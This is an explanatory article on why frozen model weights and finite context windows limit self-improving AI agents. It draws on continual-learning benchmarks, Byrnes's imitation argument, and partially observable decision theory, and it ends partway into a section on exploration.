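# Frozen Knowledge and Partial Observability as Limits on Self-Improving AI Systems

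## What are frozen knowledge and partial observability?

Frozen knowledge and partial observability are two limits on how much an AI system can learn from its own work. Both apply to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to the software agents built on them. They matter most for systems meant to improve themselves, because they must build each discovery on earlier ones.

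Frozen knowledge means that a model stops learning when its training ends, so it doesn't retain what it encounters in use. New information has to be supplied as text, and supplied again each time the model starts afresh. Partial observability means that a model must act without seeing everything that matters about its situation. It works from the text in front of it, and the decisive fact may be in a file it has not opened or may not be written down anywhere.

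The term "partial observability" comes from the mathematics of decision-making. There, what an agent knows about the unseen part of its situation is represented as a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden situation.

### Weights, context and harness

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. During training, the developer has the model predict text piece by piece and adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. The weights come to store facts as a by-product. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this stored knowledge parametric memory.

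A model is frozen when its weights stay the same after release, as they usually do. Its built-in knowledge has a cutoff, the date at which its training text stops. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model was released on September 1, 2026, with training data up to June, and Anthropic will not retire it before September 2027. By then its built-in knowledge will be at least fourteen months old. The cutoff can also vary by domain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Even with a later cutoff, a model's built-in knowledge won't include events that never enter a training set, such as last week's failed experiment on a company's own machines.

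Everything else has to come in as text. Models read text in tokens, and *Context Windows Aren't Memory* gives the rule of thumb that a token is roughly a word, or three to four characters. The context window is the most tokens a model can consider at once, and Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that the reply counts towards this limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's four current models all have windows of one million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

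A chat feels continuous only because the app sends the whole conversation again with every new message. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. A session is one run that starts with a fresh context and ends when that context is gone. (Usage varies: the engineers behind Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* use "session" for the saved log of a run, which outlives the context.)

A frozen model can still change its behaviour within a session. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar notation, it will usually continue in that notation. This is called in-context learning. The examples change the model's behaviour, but its weights stay the same.

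The software around the model is its harness. It fills the context, runs the model's commands, returns the results as text and stores files. Harness state is whatever the harness keeps between sessions (notes, code, reusable skills, logs). A model and a harness together make an agent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the word the same way.

### Monday and Tuesday

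The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an agent called autoresearch that tunes a training script, the program that trains a small model. *karpathy/autoresearch* describes its loop. The agent reads a page of instructions, edits train.py, runs it and looks at the result. If the run crashes, the agent tries a few fixes and then gives up. It saves the new version if the edit helped and restores the old one if the edit made things worse.

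On Monday morning our agent doubles the batch size, the number of examples that the script processes at a time. Twenty minutes in, the script pauses to test the half-trained model, runs out of memory and crashes. The harness copies the error message into the context. For the rest of the session, the model reads that message at every step and stops proposing large batches. When a later idea requires longer inputs, the model may infer that these would exhaust the memory too. All of this is in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

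Then the session ends and the context goes. What remains on Tuesday depends on what the harness kept.

If the agent kept nothing from Monday, it starts Tuesday with the same weights and instructions it had on Monday morning, so it will probably try the same idea again and lose another twenty minutes.

If the agent kept only the script, it is hardly better off. It restored the old batch size after the crash, so the script shows no trace of the failure. When version control follows autoresearch's pattern, the code accumulates the edits that worked, but a lesson from a failed edit survives only if the agent records it elsewhere. Tuesday's agent finds a modest batch size with no explanation and cannot tell whether someone has already tried raising it, with bad results.

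Now suppose that on Monday the agent recorded the batch size and the point at which the crash occurred in a notes file, which the harness loads at the start of each session. On Tuesday, the agent has this information in its context, although its weights still contain nothing about the crash. Anthropic's tutorial describes the same arrangement for a user's preferences, which Claude writes in a note on Tuesday and reads on Thursday. If the note isn't loaded into the context on some later day, the agent will again know nothing about the crash.

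Finally, somebody could train the model further on Monday's log overnight. The fact would then be stored in the weights, and the agent would need no note. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already widely used and weight changes after deployment as still under research. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model trains on new material.

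### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, puts all these cases into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and s for the harness state. The learner learns from the experience e, which consists of its actions, their results, and any scores or corrections. The update rule U turns experience into lasting change, and it can be a training run, a routine for writing notes, or both. The subscript n counts updates, and one task may include many.

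For a frozen model the rule reduces to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

so all lasting learning goes into s. Take away the harness state as well and the update returns θ unchanged, however rich the experience was. That is the agent whose harness kept nothing on Monday.

The context is not in the formula because it lasts for only one session. During a session, the model's next action depends on θ and on the context, c, which the harness assembles from parts of s and from what has happened in the session so far. When the session ends, only what U has moved into s or θ carries over.

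Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by how long an adaptation lasts: not at all, until the session ends, across sessions in an external store, or in the system's parameters. They call a system "frozen" only if it treats every query independently. *Continual Learning Exam* follows the more common usage, in which a model is frozen whenever its weights are fixed, even if its harness holds years of notes.

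### What counts as self-improvement

A self-improving system keeps changes to itself that make its later work better. Some definitions are broader. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) includes any system that takes part in producing a better version of itself "or of its own outputs", which would cover a chatbot that redrafts a paragraph on request. It seems better to require that the changes to the system persist. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Learning in Transition* that searching through many candidate answers can improve the reply to one query but usually leaves the system unchanged. Liu and colleagues add that even keeping the improved product is not enough unless the change also reaches something the agent will reuse. By that standard, an agent that only produces a faster training script has not improved itself.

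Keeping information does not guarantee improvement either. In May 2026 Anthropic gave its hosted agents a feature called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and picks out memories worth storing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). This changes s by design, but only measurement can show whether the agents' later work improves.

The experience also has to contain something new to the system. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that a model repeatedly told to improve its own answer, with only its earlier text to go on, will settle on a fixed point that may be fluent and wrong. A model can still catch a slip by rereading, but the studies that Liu and colleagues review give the argument some support. They found that unaided self-correction can fail or make answers worse, while reliable identification of errors improves revisions. Monday's crash is useful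 because it provided information from the machine rather than from the model.

Recursive self-improvement is a stronger notion that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that people, agents and automated tests could carry out this process together without a program rewriting its own code, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

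In terms of the formula, accumulating task knowledge changes s or θ, and recursive self-improvement changes U. The note about the batch size is task knowledge. Suppose the agent instead adopts a standing rule to give every new setting a two-minute trial that includes one test of the model, and to log each crash with its suspected cause. This would make all its later learning more efficient. The rule might sit in the same notes file as the batch-size warning, so where a change is stored does not determine which kind it is. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that a revised learning procedure stored in s can alter the effective U at the next step. A workable test, from *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), is whether a retained change affects how the next improvement comes about.

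The evidence for the weaker kind of improvement is much firmer. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tested a simulated robot that ran on a frozen language model and could change only its harness, the text that the model reads. The robot got better at families of tasks that the procedure had not used. The paper also examined whether the system got better at improving itself. The system adopted one step of this kind, but repeated runs did not establish that it was an advantage. *Recursa* (2026) reports gains on held-out tasks for a system that refines its own instructions, skills and memory, and describes extending this to the model and harness as ongoing work.

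Definitions of self-improvement vary widely. *The RSI Tax* (2026) applies "recursive self-improvement" to any use of task experience to update the state an agent carries forward, which would include the batch-size note. Yang (2026) used a much stricter definition in a doctoral defence at Stanford, requiring that a "continually self-improving AI" take new knowledge into its weights without catastrophic forgetting, generate better training material than humans supply, and design its own learning algorithm. No frozen model could qualify, whatever its harness did. These requirements are a coherent research goal, but using them as a definition rules out notes and archives before anyone has tested how much they can improve a system.

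### How the two limits come apart

Frozen knowledge holds θ fixed, while partial observability concerns what is missing from c. A system can suffer from one without the other.

An agent whose weights do update would know about the batch size by Tuesday without any note. But suppose a colleague starts another job on the same processor overnight, leaving less memory free, so that the previously safe batch size now crashes too. Training on Monday's log could not have revealed this. The agent needed to check the machine's memory, and it first needed a reason to suspect that the memory had changed.

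The reverse case is a frozen model with a complete record. The harness loads all of Monday's log into Tuesday's context, including the error message, but the model still fails to connect a crash in the fourteenth run with its plan for the two-hundredth. *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* found something close to this in 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. The models had to work out how simulated environments behaved over repeated trials, and prompting them to summarise their observations regularly allowed them to improve from trial to trial. The summaries added no new observations, so the models had been struggling to combine the ones they already had. The study identified integrating knowledge over time as the main difficulty, ahead of choosing informative actions. Those models are now old, and the study identified no intrinsic barrier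 to later ones doing better.

People who build agents also encounter the two limits as separate problems. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* lists finite context and the lack of persistent state as separate obstacles, and notes that even a million-token window fills up. In practice, though, frozen knowledge makes partial observability worse. A frozen model cannot absorb Monday's work, so that work has to pass through the context window again on Tuesday, along with whatever matters from all the days before. As the record grows and the window stays the same size, the model can see a smaller share of its own history at any one time.

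## Why does a discovery made in one session not reach the next?

On Monday, the lesson of the crash existed only as text in the context and as temporary numbers the model computed from that text.

### Where the numbers go

The harness sends the context to the model as a sequence of tokens. At each layer of the network, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token it computes another list, a query, compares it with all the keys so far and blends the values whose keys match best. The new token joins the sequence, gets a key and a value of its own, and the process repeats. In symbols, each token is a draw from

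p_θ( · | c)

a probability distribution over possible next tokens, where c includes everything generated so far.

The keys and values of old tokens don't change when new ones arrive, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. On Monday afternoon, this cache holds the processed form of the error message, and every later proposal draws on it. When the session ends, the software frees that memory for other work. None of this changes θ, because answering a request only runs the network forwards. Training changes θ by working backwards through the network from an error at the output.

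Losing the cache matters little if the text survives, because the same weights can recompute the same keys and values from it. Many providers keep the cache for a while so that prompts with the same opening take less computation, but this doesn't help a new session that opens with different text. The discovery can therefore reach the next session only through a saved record or further training. In the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen observes that no universal recipe exists for carrying what a model learns in one context into others.

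### Zero gain by construction

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference between stateless and stateful systems. A stateless system responds to the current task alone, π(xₜ), while a stateful system can also use the history of earlier tasks and rewards, π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁). The gain on a task is the system's reward when stateful minus its reward on the same task when stateless.

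Now give a long history to a system that keeps nothing. Its response depends only on xₜ, so

E[rₜ | xₜ, Hₜ₋₁] = E[rₜ | xₜ]

and the expected gain is zero. A more capable model doesn't change this, because it raises both rewards equally. A single measured gain can still differ from zero by luck, which is one reason to average over several runs, as Asawa and colleagues do.

In one of their tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, in which electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer. A stateless agent has to rediscover the difference in units whenever a question depends on it, while a stateful agent can discover it once and remember it.

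The result holds only if xₜ contains no information from earlier sessions. If Monday's agent leaves an improved train.py on the disk and Tuesday's agent opens it, the system is stateful, even if nobody meant to build a memory. The gain can also be above zero when the weights are fixed. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, captured 25.4% of the improvement available above its own stateless score.

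### How far a session can get

Suppose a result requires five discoveries, each building on the one before and taking three hours, and a session lasts eight hours. If nothing carries over between sessions, each session makes the first two discoveries and ends two hours into the third. A thousand sessions, whether run in sequence or in parallel, would still not complete the third discovery, because each starts from the beginning.

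With a reliable record of finished discoveries, the second session starts at depth two and reaches four, and the third completes the result. But the agent has to read the record. If it needs r hours to take in each recorded discovery, then the depth d grows from one session to the next by

⌊(8 − r·d) / 3⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Progress stops once reading leaves less than three hours for work, that is, once r·d exceeds 5.

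| Depth after session | No record | Record, no reading cost | 1 hour per discovery | 1.5 hours per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 (done) | 5 (done) | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | – | – | 4 |

At an hour and a half per discovery, the agent gets stuck one step short even though it has a complete and accurate record. Better summaries lower r but may leave out the detail that the next step needs.

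Assuming that every discovery takes exactly three hours understates the chance of success when each session starts over. If the times instead follow an exponential distribution with the same average, a single session has about a 13% chance of making all five discoveries, and at least one of twenty parallel copies would probably succeed. For ten discoveries, the chance falls to about one in 2,200, while an agent with a record that takes no time to read would need about four sessions. Parallel copies can therefore substitute for memory when the chain of discoveries is short, but the number of copies needed rises steeply as the chain gets longer.

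The amount of text a model rereads when it keeps its history is easy to observe. In a case study with questions about a Formula 1 database, *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) kept the accumulated history in the context. Two models ended with about 95,000 and 103,000 tokens, while the stateless baseline got a new prompt for each question. If the larger context grew steadily, reading it once for each of the 174 questions would total roughly nine million tokens. Caching makes most of those tokens cheap to reread, but the history still takes up room in the context window.

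### Reading a fact and training on it

An agent could train on its record instead of rereading it, but a fact stored in the weights is often less useful than the same fact in the context.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of giving Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts. The researchers either put documents containing the facts in the model's context or fine-tuned the model on them, which means training it further, and then asked questions without the documents in context.

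The gap between having a text in context and fine-tuning on it was largest for reversals. The training text gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, such as the director of a certain film, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the text in context, the model was almost perfect. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero because it always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. On syllogisms (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp), fine-tuning beat chance, but having the text in context worked much better. The advantage of context on reversals was smaller in a richer body of facts about 110 categories, where the model could infer the reversed statement indirectly from other statements. Context also helped little with categories that had only one fact stated about them in the documents.

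*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" adjusts the weights to produce that sentence and to answer questions close to it. The question "Who taught Aristotle?" requires a different prediction, which this training does not encourage. If the sentence is in context, the model can work out the answer. Lampinen and colleagues gave models an idealised retrieval system that always brought back a relevant past experience, and this reduced many of these failures. When an agent discovers something on Monday, nobody knows which later question will make it useful. Training on the crash log might teach the agent what happened at that batch size without leading it to recall that fact when it plans to use longer inputs.

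There are partial remedies. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the documents while they were in context, then added these to the training data. Training on them often worked better than having the documents in context, though someone has to guess beforehand which inferences will matter. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, instead rewarded Gemini 2.5 Flash for correct answers reached through long reasoning about facts in its weights. On syllogisms it did nearly as well as a model reading the documents, and the skill carried over to a separate set of facts, where adding inferences to the first set had not helped at all. Pure reversals remained far harder than when the model could see the text. In one successful attempt to name a diver who swam with the Kraken, the model recalled an architect, a hoverboard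 racer and many others, checking each against the description.

A less demanding remedy is to vary the wording of the training examples. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. After training on one repeated statement, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted a mere statement of the fact than when they required the right answer. Training on twenty-four varied examples cut that gap to three or four points. Under the lenient grading, the original model passed 91% of the questions with the fact in its prompt and 4% without it.

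These results come from small or ageing models and artificial facts, so the sizes of the gaps may not hold for current systems. But models are consistently better at using a particular new fact in an unforeseen way when they read it than when they are plainly fine-tuned on it. It doesn't follow that a model can learn a new subject by reading.

### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a discovery made in one session can't reach the next. His standard examples of continual learning are the human brain, a network that learned Atari games by trial and error, and AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself. Each has one procedure for choosing its next action and another that permanently changes the system so that later actions are better. Such learners can start from almost nothing, build on what they have learned and reach ideas that nobody showed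 them.

Language models, by contrast, get much of their ability from imitation, by predicting what people wrote next. Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict every move of the Atari network as it goes from random play to expertise over a million steps, then freezing the transformer and letting it continue alone. To keep improving as the Atari network did, the transformer would have to work out, with its own weights fixed, the result of a vast number of updates to another network's weights. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the Atari network's learning algorithm and run it. A transformer can only represent what its own computation can carry out, and Byrnes doesn't think that adding thousands of steps of written reasoning changes this. In practice, finding out where a large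 learning process leads requires running it, and that process then does the learning instead of the transformer.

He accepts that a language model can imitate a person today, or the same person after a month of introductory category theory. But he thinks it cannot imitate the growth in between, at least not in a way that would extend to someone spending years building a field absent from the training data. He also thinks a frozen model given a textbook for a wholly new science in its context would be unable to understand, criticise and extend it. A sealed data centre of such models would therefore not produce a century's worth of new science, however long their contexts.

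Byrnes does not conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they cannot lead to superintelligence. He would count a program that repeatedly trains a model on the model's own new results as a continual learner, but he doubts that such a closed loop would work.

### What counts as learning?

Critics object to defining learning as a change in weights. If an agent filled a database with a thousand textbooks' worth of new, usable knowledge, it would have acquired far more than an agent that stored a user's favourite colour, and it seems arbitrary to deny that it had learned because its weights stayed fixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes, and its update rule may alter a prompt, a memory or the weights. Frozen systems can meet at least a modest version of that standard. In *Learning on the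 Job* (2026), a frozen agent with a store of feedback from earlier work completed about 17% of tasks on a single try, compared with 6.4% without memory.

Byrnes doesn't mind if others call this continual learning, but he distinguishes keeping track of information from gaining new ways to think. He points out that no set of notebooks would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the twenty years in between.

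The argument about imitation is persuasive for a frozen network that has only its temporary activations to work with, but it doesn't settle the case of an agent that keeps a record. Such an agent needs to use the relevant part of its record well enough to make the next discovery, and then write that down, without having to predict how another learner's weights would change. In the depth example, Byrnes is in effect claiming that r is prohibitive for truly new concepts, because the model won't become fluent however long it reads. His critics expect r to stay manageable. Lampinen also raises the possibility that many discoveries don't require this kind of learning at all, noting that language models appear to have reached new insights even though a mathematician might learn a new domain more efficiently.

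*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available test of the textbook case. It is separate from the similarly named benchmark by Asawa and colleagues. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing new material, including the legal system of an invented country and programming languages that nobody had used before. Ten models from late 2025 and earlier solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the context, the success rate fell below 1%, so the models had learned almost everything they got right from the context.

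The low scores partly reflect strict marking. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each one 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Scores dropped to 11.8% on tasks that involved finding laws in data or reasoning within simulated environments, which is more worrying for a system that is supposed to make discoveries.

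Progress since then has been modest. In September 2026, *Learning to Learn from Context* reported 27.6% for the best model in a comparison that included no OpenAI or Anthropic models. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) cites a best result of 28.1%, which GPT-5.1 achieved with a procedure that checks and repairs its answers.

Training can improve a model's ability to learn from context. *Learning to Learn from Context* took public documents, changed their names and numbers so that memorised knowledge would mislead, and kept only questions that a model could answer much better with the document than without it. Training on about 10,000 such examples raised a small model's score on Dou and colleagues' benchmark from 13.7% to 24.6%. Some of that gain may come from better instruction-following, since the model's score on a test of that skill also rose, from 57.7% to 69.3%. Even so, the result suggests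 that today's scores are not a fixed limit on what frozen models can learn by reading.

None of this fully tests Byrnes's claim. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens, and an invented legal system still uses familiar ideas such as precedent and liability. A better experiment would invent a subject in which each concept depends on earlier ones, and lengthen the chain while keeping the amount of text constant. One copy of a model would get complete notes, another would train on them, and both would try to extend the subject. If Byrnes is right, the copy with notes will fail as unfamiliar concepts accumulate, even when all the notes fit in the context window. If it does as well as the trained copy, the case that weight changes are necessary becomes much weaker. The comparison would be fair only if the training worked well, which it may not. When O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into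 a model one after another, it could correctly answer at most 46% of questions about the earlier ones.

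## What can a model with a finite context window fail to see?

A model cannot learn from text that never enters its context, however well it learns from the text that does. Researchers studied how incomplete information harms decisions long before language models existed, and their results help explain when a short context window is harmless and when it severely hurts performance.

### States and beliefs

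Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from a robot that has to find its way around an office building. It has a map, but many corridors look alike, and when it tries to move it sometimes stays put or goes too far. They model its problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which has six parts:

- S, the possible states of the world (here, the places where the robot might be)
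- A, the actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this section, s is the state of the world, not the harness state. The agent acts to maximize its total reward over time, but it receives only observations, not the state. For the agent that tunes a training script, the state includes the free memory on the processor and whether a colleague's job is running there. Its observations are the text the harness returns.

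A robot that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Acting on its most likely location is better but can still go wrong, because a robot that is lost may do best to stop and read a sign. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore give it a belief state b, where b(s) is the probability of state s. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

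b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each possible state after the action. O then weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and dividing by the denominator makes the results add up to one.

Their worked example has four cells in a row, with the goal in the third. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other cells look identical. A move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that hits an end wall stays where it is. At first the robot gives cells 1, 2 and 4 a probability of one third each. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so the probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The east end is now by far the most likely position, although all the robot's observations have been the same.

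The formula uses only the previous belief, the latest action and the latest observation. The belief b already contains everything the full history implies about the current state, so an agent that chooses the best action for each b does as well as any agent that remembers everything. The full history is also enough for choosing the best action, because the agent can compute b from it.

These guarantees assume that the agent has the correct T, O and starting probabilities. A language model has no such tables and has to infer what it can from its context, c. If c leaves out part of the history, even a perfect reasoner may be unable to recover b.

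### What forgetting costs

There is no upper limit on how much reward an agent can lose by ignoring the past. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves this with a world of two states that look the same to the agent. In one state, action A earns a point and moves the agent to the other state, while action B loses a point and leaves it where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped.

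If each reward counts 90% as much as the one before it, an agent that can see the state earns a total of 10. An agent with a fixed response to its latest observation has to take the same action every time. At best, it earns one point and then loses one at every later step, for a total of −8. An agent that tosses a coin at each step averages 0. But an agent that alternates between A and B earns at least 8, and it needs to remember only its last action. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand also multiplies the loss by a thousand.

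This is a worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory can do fairly well in many partially observable problems, although finding the best such policy is computationally hard.

A finite window works well when old observations stop being informative. On a busy shared processor, for example, last month's reading of free memory is almost no help in predicting today's. The technical condition is filter stability, which requires any two beliefs to move closer together with each action and observation. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) proves that under conditions of this kind, the error from using only the last N steps shrinks exponentially as N grows. Without such forgetting, according to *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026), there seems to be little hope of a guarantee,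 because important information could lie arbitrarily far back. For a self-improving system, old observations often stay informative. If a batch size exhausts the memory of an otherwise idle machine in week one, it will still do so in week ten.

### The corridor

The simplest task in which a window fails is the T-maze, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits to Bakker (2001). At step 0, the agent sees a cue that shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. The corridor looks the same throughout, and the agent reaches the junction at step N.

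Suppose the window holds the last W observations. If W is N or less, the cue has dropped out by the time the agent has to turn. Both directions are then equally likely given everything the agent can see, so reasoning cannot raise its success rate above 50%. If W is at least N + 1, the agent can succeed every time. In a corridor of 100 steps, enlarging the window from 10 observations to 100 does not improve the success rate, but enlarging it to 101 lets the agent succeed every time. The agent can also save the cue as one bit at step 0 and carry it along, which lets it succeed every time in a corridor of any length.

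*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured how much information networks carry down the corridor. The networks learned by imitating an expert in corridors of 5 to 80 steps. In theory, a choice among n equally likely cues requires log₂ n bits. The successful networks carried 1.00 to 1.50 bits for a two-way cue and exactly 2.00 bits for a four-way cue. They carried no information after the junction.

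Recurrent networks maintain an internal state of fixed size and update it at every step. A standard transformer instead looks back over the stored text, and Pramanik, Elelimy and colleagues (2023) point out in *AGaLiTe* that restricting it to a window limits what it can recall. They built transformer variants that carry a fixed-size state forward, and in a small T-maze these performed as well as designs that need more computing resources.

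Memory also affects whether an agent should bother to gather information. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), a simulated agent can visit a side room to find out which object marks the goal. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of losing its memory, it learns to observe the object for longer, and with a 70% chance, it learns to go back and check. With no memory, it skips the room and guesses. By the same logic, an agent whose harness keeps nothing between sessions has little reason to run a diagnostic experiment in the last hour of a session.

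### Choosing what to keep

One bit is enough in the corridor because the agent knows from the start what the junction will require. Suppose instead that it passes m signs, each equally likely to point left or right, and learns only at the junction which sign applies. It has room to remember k of them. If it remembers the right one it succeeds, and otherwise it guesses, so its success rate is

k/m + ½(1 − k/m) = ½ + k/(2m)

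With a hundred signs and room for ten, the agent is right 55% of the time. If it had known in advance which sign would apply, it would have needed to store only one bit to be right 100% of the time.

A summary can do somewhat better than copying. The agent could divide the signs into ten groups of ten and record the more common direction in each group. It would then turn the right way about 62% of the time, and the information-theoretic limit for any scheme that stores ten bits is about 68%. With a summary, though, the agent is rarely sure of any particular sign, whereas an agent with ten exact copies knows which ten answers are reliable.

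Knowing what is likely to matter helps far more. If ten of the signs account for 80% of the junctions and the agent keeps those ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. Experienced researchers use this kind of knowledge to decide what to write in a lab notebook, but Monday's agent has less of it. A harness can postpone the choice of what to keep by storing the whole log on disk, but the agent then has to realise at the right moment that there is something to look up.

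### Thirteen radio channels

The benchmark by Asawa and colleagues includes a more realistic version of this problem, Blind Spectrum Monitoring. The agent monitors a radio band 168 megahertz (MHz) wide and must work out which parts of it belong to transmitters. It gets 90 scans, each listing the signals detectable at that moment. Transmitters broadcast for long stretches and then fall silent for long stretches, without warning. After every scan, the agent reports all the channels it believes exist, including the silent ones. Its score for that scan is the amount of spectrum in both the reported and the true channels, divided by the amount in either.

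In one example, the seventh scan contains two signals, 18 and 22 MHz wide. An agent with memory also reports a 20 MHz channel that appeared in two of the six earlier scans but not in this one. If these were the only three channels, an agent using only the current scan would score 40/60, or 0.67, and the agent with memory would score 1.

The full task has 13 channels. Five wide ones dominate the first 30 scans, four narrow ones begin to appear between them in the next 30, and all 13 become active in the last 30. The band seems to the agent to be changing, but the scoring uses all 13 channels from the start. A perfect total of 90 is unrealistic because the agent would have to report channels before it had evidence of them.

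Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems built on five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Subtracting each system's gain from its total gives its stateless score, which is 19.8 for all twelve. Presumably each model just reports the signals it can see, and a better model has nothing more to find in a single scan. The systems differ only in what they make of earlier scans. These are the totals for GPT-5.4:

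| What the harness carries from scan to scan | Total (out of 90) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.8 |
| A playbook revised after each scan (ACE) | 19.8 |
| Notes that the model keeps up to date | 31.9 |
| A conversation that is compacted as it grows (Codex, one run) | 32.8 |
| Extracted memories, with the ten most relevant retrieved (Mem0) | 33.8 |
| The whole history | 46.2 |

The weights are the same in every row, so the differences come from the harness. In POMDP terms, the harness is part of the observation function O because it determines what the model observes of the world. If the harness discards the only scan in which a channel appeared, the model cannot distinguish that channel from one that never existed. A harness that trims every command's output to its last fifty lines can also hide the cause of a crash.

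Even with the whole history, GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.51 per scan. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark's public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026.

### What is hidden from a self-improving system

An agent's earlier attempts are the easiest thing to recover, because they were text that the harness can save and reload.

Saved text doesn't reflect changes made after it was written, so a record that was accurate when saved can later mislead. In Asawa and colleagues' database task, a new column of electronics prices is added halfway through, and the old column remains with outdated values. A query that the agent saved earlier still runs but returns a plausible, wrong price, and the agent would need a reason to check the database again. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers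 were wrong. A frozen model has the same problem with anything that has changed since its training cutoff.

The effect of an agent's own changes on its later performance is even harder to see, because nobody knows it until someone measures it. In another of the benchmark's tasks, an agent submits 75 sales forecasts for a furniture retailer and receives a single score. After scoring 0.945, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York and flattened that forecast to about 228 a year. When the next score was 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand for the same product and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. The agent couldn't tell from a single score which of the 75 forecasts were wrong.

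*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) separates this problem, credit assignment, from memory. In the corridor, the agent may have to remember a cue from a hundred steps earlier, but the reward for its turn comes immediately. By contrast, a change to an agent's standing instructions is easy to remember, but its consequences are spread over weeks of work. A longer window doesn't solve this, because the agent needs comparisons to judge the change's effects.

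An agent may need many runs to tell whether an edit to a training script helped. Suppose the script's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an edit improves the average by 0.005. If the agent runs each version once, the edited version scores higher only 64% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the agent would need about 63 runs of each version.

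### Stones and potions

A model can also fail when nothing is missing from its context. *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* (2025) tested models in two simulated games, Feature World and Alchemy, where a window of 200,000 tokens was large enough for every task.

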